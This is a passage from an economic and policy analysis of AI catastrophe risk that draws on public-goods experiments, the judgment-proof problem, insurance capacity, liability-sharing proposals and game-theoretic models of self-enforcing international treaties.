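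Governments can borrow to make future people contribute. A state could pay a developer to wait and leave the debt to the generation that benefits. Future taxpayers might welcome this, but nobody can ask them, and today's voters might prefer to borrow the money and spend it on themselves.

That leaves the goodwill of people alive now, who may care about their grandchildren or about humanity in general. Several experiments have measured how far people act on this goodwill when doing so costs them money.

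### Paying to avoid a loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which the players themselves would bear any loss. Each player in a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version of the game.

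Players who shared the cost equally would each pay €20 and keep €20 for certain. If nobody paid anything, each would keep an average of €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at the 50% risk and €36 at the 10% risk. Paying therefore clearly made sense only at the highest risk. Even then, only half of the groups reached the target, although the others came close. At the lower risks, groups generally failed.

Failure at the 10% risk was quite reasonable, because the players kept more money on average by accepting the risk. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely may refuse to pay for the same reason, without being short-sighted. The failures at the 90% risk are more worrying, because those groups did not prevent a loss that they themselves were likely to suffer soon.

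Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, then postponed the reward. Players now kept any of their €40 that they had not paid in, regardless of the outcome. Each would also receive another €45 if the group reached €120. If it did not, they had a 90% chance of losing that extra money. Some groups would get the €45 per player the next day and others after seven weeks. For the rest, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit people decades later.

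In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2020), Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the next-day and tree versions with 180 people at an Australian university. They added a version in which players read short messages about what they would leave behind. The table shows their results alongside those of the original experiment, reported in the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013).

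| Experiment | Reward for reaching 120 | Groups that succeeded | Average paid in per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacquet and colleagues | €45 each the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| | €45 each after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| | Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | $45 each the next day | 9 of 10 | $117 |
| | Trees | 2 of 10 | $77 |
| | Trees, with messages | 7 of 10 | $105 |

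At a discount rate of 5% a year, a seven-week wait reduces the value of €45 by only about 30 cents, yet the average group paid in €25 less. The players may have been very impatient, or they may have expected the others to be. With only ten groups in each version, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

The tree version changed who benefited as well as when. A player would end up with €40 by paying nothing and €20 by paying a fair share, so selfish groups would have paid nothing. The groups paid €57 on average, and one paid as much as €116, according to Jacquet's account in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*. Some of this generosity may have had little to do with trees, because the common account paid for advertising about climate protection.

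Jacquet and colleagues overstated their results when they wrote that they "experimentally confirm" that climate negotiations will probably fail if countries can make short-term gains only by defecting. The players were anonymous and could not punish or reward each other, and Jacquet herself thought that they would otherwise have cooperated more. AI companies and governments know who their rivals are and can bargain with them.

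The messages in the Australian experiment were about the players' own deaths, the helplessness of future generations and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War. Each was only about 250 words long, so the improvement from two successful groups to seven is striking. But the players also had a signed letter promising that success would pay for 72 trees. Hurlstone and colleagues expected such messages to work less well when the benefit was uncertain, and an AI agreement could not offer a benefit that definite.

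A small disaster may not make people more likely to prevent a larger one later. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading* describes an experiment in which some groups faced smaller losses before the final deadline. Many of these groups suffered the early losses, but they reached the final target only as often as groups that faced none. A minor AI accident might likewise fail to produce an agreement, although it could also change laws and public opinion, which the experiment did not include.

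### Voting to protect later players

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which each group's choices affected later players. Five online players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another group of five. If they took more, all later groups got nothing. Later players could not reward or punish earlier ones.

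When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. The main cause was a minority who took far more than a sustainable share. If four players take 10 each, a fifth who takes 20 brings the total to 60, enough to destroy the pool.

In other groups, players voted. Each proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, the middle of the five proposals. If three players propose 10 and two propose 20, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 and the pool survives. Groups that voted consistently preserved the pool. Hauser and colleagues explain that voting let a cooperative majority restrain the others and reassured players who would hold back only if their restraint would achieve something.

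Voting worked only when it bound everyone. If three players must take the median vote of 10 each but the other two can still take 20 each, the total is 70 and the pool is lost. A safety agreement among three of five AI developers could fail the same way.

The experiment is better evidence for majority rule than for bargaining, because outvoted players had to accept a result that left them worse off. Majority rule also protects people who come later only while most voters want to protect them, and each new group votes again. If every group has a 95% chance of voting to preserve the pool, the chance that it survives ten votes is about 60%. The players also knew exactly how much they could safely take, whereas *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that cooperation collapses when people do not know where a dangerous threshold is.

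People also cooperate more with future generations when they may be part of them. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, gave participants a 50% chance of passing a shared resource on to themselves. This increased cooperation, except when participants also heard recordings of people chatting, which may have made the group seem larger. Many of the people now running AI companies will probably be alive in 20 years, so they still have a personal stake in risks that arrive then.

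Another approach is to appoint someone to speak for future people. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which groups of three acted more sustainably when one member was assigned to represent later generations. Such a representative can argue for future people but cannot collect money from them or promise anything on their behalf.

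### The case for agreeing early

Delaying the start of a limit can also make it easier to agree on. A leader who ignores everything after the next four years also ignores the burden of a limit that starts in year five, and so might sign a strict treaty and leave a successor to comply with it.

A better reason to agree early is that nobody knows yet who will lose by the deal. Oil companies have the same reason to agree before they drill. Suppose a limit on AI would leave whichever of two states turns out to be ahead 40 units worse off and the other 60 units better off. While each has an even chance of being ahead, each expects to gain 10, so both can sign. Once they know which of them is ahead, that state expects to lose 40 and will refuse unless the other compensates it.

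Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In Forethought's example, each country has 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning a race for overwhelming superiority. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. If they agree to share, each gets 5,000.

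Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in what a power controls is worth the same to it, so that going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A power with probability *p* of winning then values the race as highly as a guaranteed 10,000ᵖ. At even odds this is 100, a fiftieth of what it would get by sharing. The table extends the example to a race in which one power pulls ahead.

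| Leading power's chance of winning | Least the leading power would accept | Least the other power would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

The leading power would accept an even split until its chance of winning reached about 92%. Above that, it would demand more than half, and if it were certain to win, it would have no reason to bargain.

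This argument depends heavily on how the powers value resources. A government that cared only about the average quantity would value an even race at 5,000.5 and turn down a guaranteed 5,000. The powers must also roughly agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310, and there is only 10,000 to divide. But they could be somewhat overconfident and still reach a deal, for example if each put its own chances at 90%.

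The deal in this example divides the rewards of AI but does not directly limit its dangers. It could still make AI safer, because a power that is sure of half the rewards has less reason to cut corners in order to finish first.

Uncertainty makes an agreement easier to sign, but a power that later learns it would win can break the agreement and take 10,000 instead of 5,000. Forethought accepts that sanctions and reputational damage would not stop a power that was about to dominate all the others. This is the problem Acemoglu described, and it gets worse as the uncertainty disappears.

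Forethought considers several ways to enforce such a deal, including repeated dealings in which each side punishes small breaches and AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the governments that built them. The powers would have to rely on these systems before anyone had properly tested them. Forethought is fairly unsure whether such a deal is possible, but more hopeful than not.

An unreliable deal may still be worth signing. Suppose each power thinks the deal has an even chance of holding and that, if it collapses, they will race with even odds of winning. Signing is then worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed 707 under Forethought's way of valuing resources, compared with 100 for racing. This assumes that a failed deal leaves nobody worse off, but a power that slowed down while its rival cheated would have worse than even odds.

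The powers could instead sign for a limited period and then renegotiate. Forethought points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years. The review clause may have made it possible to sign the treaty, because the parties did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But if one power is stronger when an AI agreement expires, it will demand better terms. Both powers could foresee this and start racing again before the agreement expires.

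A permanent deal is riskier for people who have no part in it. Forethought's general case for early deals is that every party expects to gain and nobody else is hurt, but future people are not parties, and they would live with a division of resources chosen by governments that knew much less than they do. Forethought also worries about rash decisions. It gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth and most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. Its suggested safeguards include limits on how much anyone can commit and ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. A power to cancel would protect future people from a bad agreement but also make it easier for a later government to abandon a good one.

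## Risks that cannot be sold, insured or compensated

The third premise in the argument for intermediaries is that AI risk is nontransferable, which can mean three things. The harm may be irreparable, so that no later payment could make up for it. The exposure may be uninsurable, so that no insurer or investor will take it on. Or the parties may have nothing like money to transfer value from one to the other, a condition economists call nontransferable utility.

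A risk can have any one of these properties without the others:

| Example | Could money repair the harm? | Would an insurer take the exposure? | Can the parties pay each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver kills a pedestrian | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI model's errors cost a bank $5 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| A quarry that needs a council's permission to blast cracks windows | Yes | Yes | No |

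The driver's insurer can pay the pedestrian's family but cannot restore a life. The bank has lost only money, but no policy is large enough to cover the loss. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and the head of one AI insurer says of cover in the billions that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The quarry can pay for windows, but paying councillors for their votes would be bribery. The worst AI catastrophes may cause harm that money cannot repair, create losses too large to insure, and involve decisions that cannot legitimately be bought.

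### Paying before the event

Parties can bargain over a risk of irreparable harm beforehand, even though liability, which relies on payment afterwards, cannot remedy the harm. In the earlier two-party example, early deployment exposed the neighbour to an expected harm of 70. That could be a 1% chance of losing 7,000, and the neighbour could still pay the developer 55 to wait, even if no court could repair the loss. Workers make the opposite trade when they accept extra pay to bear the risks of dangerous jobs, though few would accept any sum for certain death.

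The size of the harm matters if the neighbour is poor. A neighbour with only 30 cannot pay the 40 that the developer needs, so the developer deploys. If the neighbour has the right to refuse deployment, it does not have to pay, and the developer waits. The outcome therefore depends on who holds the legal right at the start, contrary to the stronger version of the Coase theorem.

Bargaining may correct an inefficient outcome that liability causes. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, study accidents that either side could prevent, where death or serious injury means the victim is only partly compensated. They find that liability can then lead to several stable outcomes, some of them inefficient.

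Suppose criminals could use an AI model to attack a hospital, causing 100 in harm, of which the developer would have to pay 60. The developer could prevent the attack for 10, and the hospital could prevent it for 30. If the hospital expects the developer to do nothing, it spends 30 to avoid an uncompensated loss of 40. The developer then has no reason to spend 10, although that would have been cheaper. If the hospital instead paid the developer 20 to prevent the attack, both would be 10 better off.

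### Finding someone to take the exposure

Coase's argument does not require an insurer, but an insurer would make bargaining easier. It would put a price on the danger and could charge less to a developer that waited. Without an insurer, the parties have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe themselves.

The insurance cover on sale is far smaller than the possible harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company in any industry has more than $20 billion of commercial cover. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and Covid cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, according to Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. When Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, it warned that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according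 to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers are also withdrawing from smaller risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

Insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could produce claims from a large part of the economy. The technology also changes too fast for records of past losses to be much use. They still think policies worth billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and set standards together. Several of them, including the lead author, work for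 insurers and so have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Developers could also sell some of the exposure to investors through catastrophe bonds. The buyer puts up money in advance, earns high interest and loses the money if the catastrophe happens. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Trout and colleagues note that somebody would still have to work out how dangerous the models are, and developers know much more about that than investors.

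Being unable to get rid of a risk is also a reason to bargain. A neighbour who can insure cheaply may prefer to buy insurance and let the developer go ahead, while one who cannot insure can spend money only on prevention.

### Trading in kind

The lack of a common currency hinders a bargain more directly, because without side payments each party has to gain from the terms themselves. In the two-party example, waiting leaves the developer 40 worse off, so it refuses to wait if the neighbour cannot pay.

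Money may be a poor way to secure AI agreements. A government would find it hard to tell its voters that it had sold a military lead for cash. Trout argues that the heads of AI companies believe whoever wins the race will decide the fate of humanity, and a person who believes that may not be willing to give up the race for any amount of money.

Issue linkage, which means settling two or more matters in a single deal, can partly replace money. Suppose the developer and the neighbour are states, and the neighbour bans the export of advanced chips to the developer. If the neighbour lifted the ban, the developer would gain 50 and the neighbour would lose 20. Neither state would make its concession alone. But if the developer waits and the neighbour lifts the ban, the developer gains a net 10 and the neighbour a net 50.

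States do make such trades. In 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. Vladimir Putin said this would help Russia ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which it did later that year.

Linkage is less flexible than money because concessions often come in fixed sizes. If lifting the ban were worth only 35 to the developer, the trade would fail, even though any payment between 40 and 70 would work. The concession can also defeat the purpose of the deal, as it would here if the chips let the developer build a more dangerous model. And each added issue brings in more people who may object, such as chipmakers or army chiefs.

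### The judgment-proof problem

A company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident exactly like one that causes $30,000 of harm, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

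A developer with assets of 10 and a 1% chance of causing harm of 10,000 creates an expected harm of 100 but expects to pay only 0.1. If every 1 it spends on safety halves the remaining chance of catastrophe, the first 1 prevents 50 of expected harm but saves the developer only 0.05, so the developer spends nothing. The table shows how much developers with different assets would spend on safety if they had to pay for harm up to the value of their assets.

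| Developer's assets | Spending on safety | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Remaining expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.125% | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.016% | 1.6 |

Shavell shows that a negligence rule, under which a developer pays only if it took too little care, gives a stronger incentive to take care than liability for every catastrophe. Suppose the law requires spending of 6. A developer with assets of 4,000 would spend 5 if it were liable for every catastrophe but 6 under the negligence rule, because spending 1 more frees it from liability. Neither rule changes what the developer with assets of 10 spends.

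That developer also has no reason to insure. Full cover would cost at least 100, ten times its assets, and nearly all of the premium would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave to the victims. If the law made insurance compulsory, the developer would have to find investors willing to pay the premium, and they would do so only if they expected the model to earn more than that. But Shavell concludes, both in the original paper and in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004), that compulsory cover makes the insured more careful when insurers can observe their care and less careful when insurers cannot.

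Real frontier developers are much richer than the one in the example. Trout asked in 2025 which of them could survive an unexpected bill for $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many of the start-ups might go bankrupt. But by October 2026 Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash, and had also committed to spend some $800 billion on computing power, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That cash could pay for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, but would cover less than 1% of the cost of Covid.

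### Charging for the risk in advance

One proposed solution is for governments to charge developers before anything goes wrong. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for a disaster. The scheme would work in four steps:

1. A government agency decides how bad each type of disaster would be.
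2. Experts, including the developers themselves, estimate how likely each one is. They earn a reward for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best policy for anyone who expects most of the others to be honest.
3. The agency combines the estimates into a fee. It can leave out a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee, which removes the incentive to play down the danger.
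4. The government uses the money for purposes such as safety research, adding more to projects that many developers support.

In the example above, the fee would be 100. The developer would gladly spend 6 on safety if that reduced the fee to 1.6.

Extinction would make the government's half of the exchange worthless, and Trout concedes in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof too. The fee, effectively a Pigouvian tax, would still discourage risky projects because developers pay it before any catastrophe. A Coasean payment works despite irreparable harm for the same reason.

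Setting the right fee is much harder. If the agency valued eight billion lives at $1 million each, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost a developer $8 billion, and a 1% chance would cost it $80 trillion, which amounts to a ban. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least this much. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert gave a 5% chance of AI causing an extinction-level event, while one in ten said 25% or more. Rewarding honesty can reveal what experts think, but they may all be wrong.

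The fee also has to reflect what each developer does. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear plants paid for a similar guarantee. They were based on a plant's maximum power, so operators could reduce them only by designing smaller plants. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. Unless the AI fee also falls when a developer takes more care, it will have the same defect. A developer in another country would pay nothing, so governments would have to agree on the scheme before it could cover the whole industry.

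Trout's paper also discusses the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal to use punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done. If an accident that did harm of 10 had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe that did harm of 10,000, a court could add punitive damages of 100. Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages, that courts would be guessing at the probabilities and that developers might prefer to spend their money on lawyers. The proposal would also be useless against a catastrophe that came without a smaller accident first.

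### Making the industry pay

Friedman proposes that when one frontier developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the others should pay the rest, each in proportion to how risky it was. A formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue would set the shares. He argues that this would give developers a reason to watch each other, share safety tools and negotiate common standards, since a rival's accident could cost them a great deal of money.

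A developer might become careless if its rivals would cover its liabilities. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals would pay only after the developer had run out of money. But he worries that bankruptcy could put its staff and technology into less scrupulous hands, so he considers other thresholds, including a fixed sum. He also accepts that the scheme is "not a panacea" and would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable.

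The industry's combined wealth limits how much the scheme can do. Five developers with 10 each could together pay 50 towards harm of 10,000. If that harm had a 1% chance of happening, the scheme would raise the expected payment from 0.1 to 0.5, against expected harm of 100. Ten companies as rich as Anthropic could pay about $1.3 trillion, or 8% of the cost of Covid.

Trout and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for American nuclear power, with three layers of cover for a meltdown: insurers pay about the first $500 million, the industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion, and the government comes after that. They suggest a comparable system for AI, perhaps with an insurer that developers would own jointly and that would hold them to common standards, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does.

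These promises to pay are worthless if everyone is dead, and owing money to rivals would not deter a developer that expects to die with them. The best hope is that precautions against smaller disasters would also make extinction less likely, as Trout expects if both have the same causes. This seems plausible for measures such as keeping criminals away from a dangerous model, but less so for a danger that appears only in systems more capable than any that have already failed.

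### The creator's own exposure

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill its creators too, so they have a selfish reason for caution. Shavell's model leaves this out because it counts only money. Trout similarly criticizes the model for ignoring future profits and everything else a company's leaders care about. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

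Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 in harm is the value that the developer's owners put on their own lives. They will then spend 3 on safety, like the developer with assets of 1,000 in the table, whereas liability alone led them to spend nothing.

The owners' caution does not increase with the danger to other people. If the catastrophe would do harm of 10 million, they still lose only 1,000 and still spend 3 on precautions, when it would be worth spending 16. They also disregard other people's losses when deciding whether to go ahead at all. If rushing earns them an extra 40, they will hold back only if it adds more than 4% to the chance of catastrophe. Counting everyone's losses, the limit should be 0.0004%. In general, a creator who bears one part in 10,000 of the harm will accept a probability 10,000 times too high. The employees of a company of 5,000 are fewer than one in a million of the people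 extinction would kill.

Rivals further weaken self-preservation as a reason for restraint. If other companies already create a 10% chance of catastrophe and joining them adds only half a percentage point, the owners weigh an expected loss of 5 against a gain of 40. Musk described similar reasoning in remarks that Friedman quotes, saying he had been "dragging my feet" on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that it was now "pedal to the metal". His fear seems to have restrained him only while he thought restraint would make a difference.

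In its share filing, Anthropic says that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, according to Friedman. The company is carrying on, perhaps because its leaders discount the danger to themselves or believe that the world is safer with them in the race than without them. That belief would give them a selfish reason to go faster.

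A developer's concern for its own safety can still lower the price of an agreement. In the two-party example, the neighbour had to pay the developer at least 40 to delay. If the developer expected to lose 30 by deploying early, a payment of 10 would be enough, although the developer would have good reason to hide that expected loss until they had agreed on a price.

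## Agreements with no court to enforce them

An international tribunal can rule against a state, but nobody can make the state obey. States therefore need self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps because it gains more by keeping them than by breaking them.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) worked out how much such agreements can achieve for shared resources like the climate and the ozone layer. Nobody can force a country to sign a treaty, and a country that has signed can withdraw. So a treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

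### Why treaties stay small

A simple version of the argument has ten identical states, each of which can hold back its most dangerous AI work. A state that does so gives up 3.5, and each of the ten, including that state, gains 1. A state acting alone would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so it doesn't hold back. If all ten hold back, each ends up with 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

The members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. With *k* members, restraint gives each a benefit of *k* and a loss of 3.5, so it leaves them better off only if there are at least four.

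| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| Five | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Nine | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| Ten | 6.5 | no outsiders | 65 |

A treaty of four states is stable. If one member left, the other three would abandon the treaty, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined as the fifth member would get 1.5, but it gets 4 by staying out. Larger treaties lose members for the same reason. In a treaty of ten, each state gets 6.5 but could get 9 by leaving if the other nine carried on. The ten states together therefore get 26 under the stable treaty, out of a possible 65.

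In general, if restraint costs a state *c* and gives every state *b*, the stable treaty has the smallest number of members *k* for which *kb* is at least *c*. This size does not depend on the number of states. With 100 states, the treaty would still have four members, but it would capture 4% of the possible gain instead of 40%. The size does depend on the cost of restraint, as the next table shows for ten states.

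| Cost of restraint | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain | Gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Everyone joins only when there is hardly anything to gain. A treaty with many signatories is therefore not necessarily a sign of success.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the "small coalition paradox". In his version, where countries choose how much to cut their emissions and each further cut costs more than the last, stable coalitions have only two or three members. Ten identical countries would form five pairs and price carbon emissions at about a fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus also reports that Barrett's 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* reviewed existing treaties and found very few that had made countries do much more for a global public good than they would have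 done anyway. Those few relied on penalties from outside the treaty's own subject, such as trade restrictions.

Real states differ in size, and a large one has more reason to act alone because it suffers more of the harm. In Nordhaus's model, a country with a tenth of the world's economy suffers a tenth of the damage and sets its carbon price at a tenth of the efficient level. Two countries with half the world's economy each would set it at half. A state's effort in the model depends on its share of the harm, so AI is not necessarily an easier problem than the climate just because two states lead in it. If two states did all the dangerous work but each suffered only a tenth of the harm, they would make only a tenth of the efficient effort.

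### Punishing cheats

So far we have assumed that each state decides only once whether to join. In practice, states deal with each other for decades. Scholars of international relations argued in the 1980s that this lets states enforce agreements themselves, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation later.

The earlier game between two developers shows when the threat is strong enough. Treat its payoffs as yearly earnings:

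- *T*, the temptation, is what a developer earns by rushing while the other waits (100).
- *R*, the reward, is what each earns if both wait (60).
- *P*, the punishment, is what each earns if both rush (40).

Suppose each developer waits as long as the other does and rushes forever after the first violation. A developer that cheats gains 40 in the first year and loses 20 in every later year. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the developer's discount factor, δ, the value it puts today on 1 received a year from now. At a discount rate of 5%, δ is 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

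1. Waiting forever is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating is worth *T* in the first year and *P* in every later year, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).
3. Waiting is at least as good if *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*.
4. Rearranged, this becomes δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these numbers, δ has to be at least 40/60, or two-thirds, so even a developer that discounted the future at 50% a year would have just enough reason to keep the agreement.

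The "year" in this calculation stands for the time it takes the other side to notice cheating and respond. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) derives an equivalent condition that includes this delay explicitly. At a discount rate of 5%, the two developers could take up to eight years to respond to cheating and the deal would still hold. If rushing alone earned 1,000 a year instead of 100, they would have to respond within about five months. The more a party can gain by cheating, the more the agreement depends on quick verification, meaning checks that the parties are keeping to it.

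The game may also end before the punishment has much effect. If it continues each year with probability *q*, a payoff of 1 next year is worth only δ*q* today, so the condition becomes δ*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). At a 5% discount rate, *q* must be at least 0.7, so a deal between the two developers would hold as long as the yearly chance of the game ending was no more than 30%. This assumes that neither side can influence when the game ends, but in an AI race a developer might cheat in order to end the game by winning.

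An agreement is harder to sustain when its final year is known than when it is uncertain. Nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so both developers cheat then. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Fearon points out that cooperation collapses this way only if everyone knows the exact end date, which is rarely true of a treaty.

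Punishment becomes harder when there are more parties. If one of the ten states cheats, the other nine can punish it by abandoning restraint. But each of the nine would lose 5.5 by doing so, and all would rather ignore the cheat and keep to the agreement. Nordhaus compares such penalties to a doomsday device, because they also hurt whoever uses them. Barrett's second model is a repeated game in which the punishers must have no reason to call off the punishment. In this model, too, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

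A limited punishment can be more credible. Suppose one of the ten states cheats. The next year, it must return to restraint while three others suspend theirs. The cheat gained 2.5 in the first year, when it got 9 instead of 6.5, and it loses 3 in the second. Each of the three punishers gets 7 instead of 6.5, so none has a reason to skip the punishment. This deters cheating if δ is at least 0.83. A state that refused to return to restraint would face the same punishment again. All ten could therefore keep to the treaty, which is much better than a stable treaty of four.

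Each of the other six states also loses 3 from the punishment, so they would pay the three punishers to forgive the offence, and a state that expected forgiveness would cheat. With AI, the three punishers would also spend their year off doing dangerous work that the treaty was meant to stop.

### Holding out for better terms

States that care a lot about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, but they may take longer to reach one. Fearon's explanation is that states almost always have many possible deals to choose from and disagree about which is best. The longer they expect a deal to last, the more it is worth fighting over the terms.

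In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Both deals are better than none, but each state prefers a different one. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in, and the deal begins once one of them does. In his numerical example, a state gets 1 a year under its preferred deal, 0 under the other and −5 while there is no deal.

At a discount rate of 10%, better terms that bring a state an extra 1 a year forever are worth 10 today. A state loses 5 a year while it waits, so it breaks even by holding out if its rival would take about two years on average to give in. If both sides give in at that rate, they reach a deal after one year on average. At a discount rate of 5%, better terms are worth 20, each side gives in at half the rate, and the average wait is two years. At 1%, the average wait is ten years.

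Long standoffs are the worst case in this model, which also has equilibria in which one side gives in sooner. Real negotiators can usually also compromise, and in standard models they do so at once if each knows how much the other loses from delay. If they do not know, delay may return, because a state can show that it can manage without a deal by refusing to settle. In Fearon's version with private information, the state that loses less from having no agreement holds out longer and tends to get its way. In talks on AI, the government least worried about the technology would have this advantage.

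Fairly even terms are easier to enforce. Suppose the two developers agreed to earn 45 and 75 a year instead of 60 each. The developer earning 45 would gain 55 by cheating and would keep its word only if its discount factor were at least 0.92, compared with 0.67 under the even split. A developer that demands too large a share may therefore end up with a partner that cheats.

According to the model, a deal for a limited period is easier to reach because each side has less to gain by holding out for better terms. This is an argument for signing an AI agreement for five years instead of forever, although a shorter agreement also gives each side less to lose by breaking it.

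Fearon's model also implies that high compliance with past treaties is weak evidence of how states would treat a strict limit on AI. He cites several studies that found little cheating and little fear of it. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, saw few signs of such fear at the 1978 Bonn summit on economic policy. But states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they do not expect to be able to enforce, so they may sign something vague instead or not negotiate at all. Compliance may therefore be high because states promise only what they can enforce.

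### Counting signatures

The simplest remedy for small treaties is a clause that brings the deal into force only when enough parties have signed, like the one the four developers could put in their contract. In theory, this can stabilize a treaty of any size from four states up. With a minimum of seven, for example, the seven members get 3.5 each and the three outsiders get 7 each, for a total of 45.5.

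As before, the clause works only if the others would give up after a refusal. Nine states could instead get 5.5 each by signing a new treaty without the clause. The clause also governs only entry. If a member can withdraw later without ending the treaty, it can sign to bring the others in and then leave.

### Penalising outsiders

Members can also penalize states that stay out. Suppose each member of the ten-state treaty restricts trade with every outsider, which lowers the outsider's payoff by 0.6 and doesn't change the member's. A state that left would get 9 − 5.4 = 3.6 instead of the 6.5 it gets as a member, so it stays.

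The same penalty fails if too few states impose it. An outsider facing a treaty of four would get 4 − 2.4 = 1.6, but only 1.5 if it joined. A treaty that starts with four members therefore stays at four, while one that starts with six grows to ten. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, argues for this reason that trade restrictions bring every country in only if each is assured that the others will join. The Montreal Protocol used such restrictions to protect the ozone layer.

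Nordhaus proposed a version of this for the climate. Members of his "climate club" would keep the price of carbon emissions above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A tariff based on the carbon content of each product would put much less pressure on outsiders, because many emissions come from things that countries hardly trade. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity. A penalty limited to AI products would have the same weakness against a state building AI for its own army.

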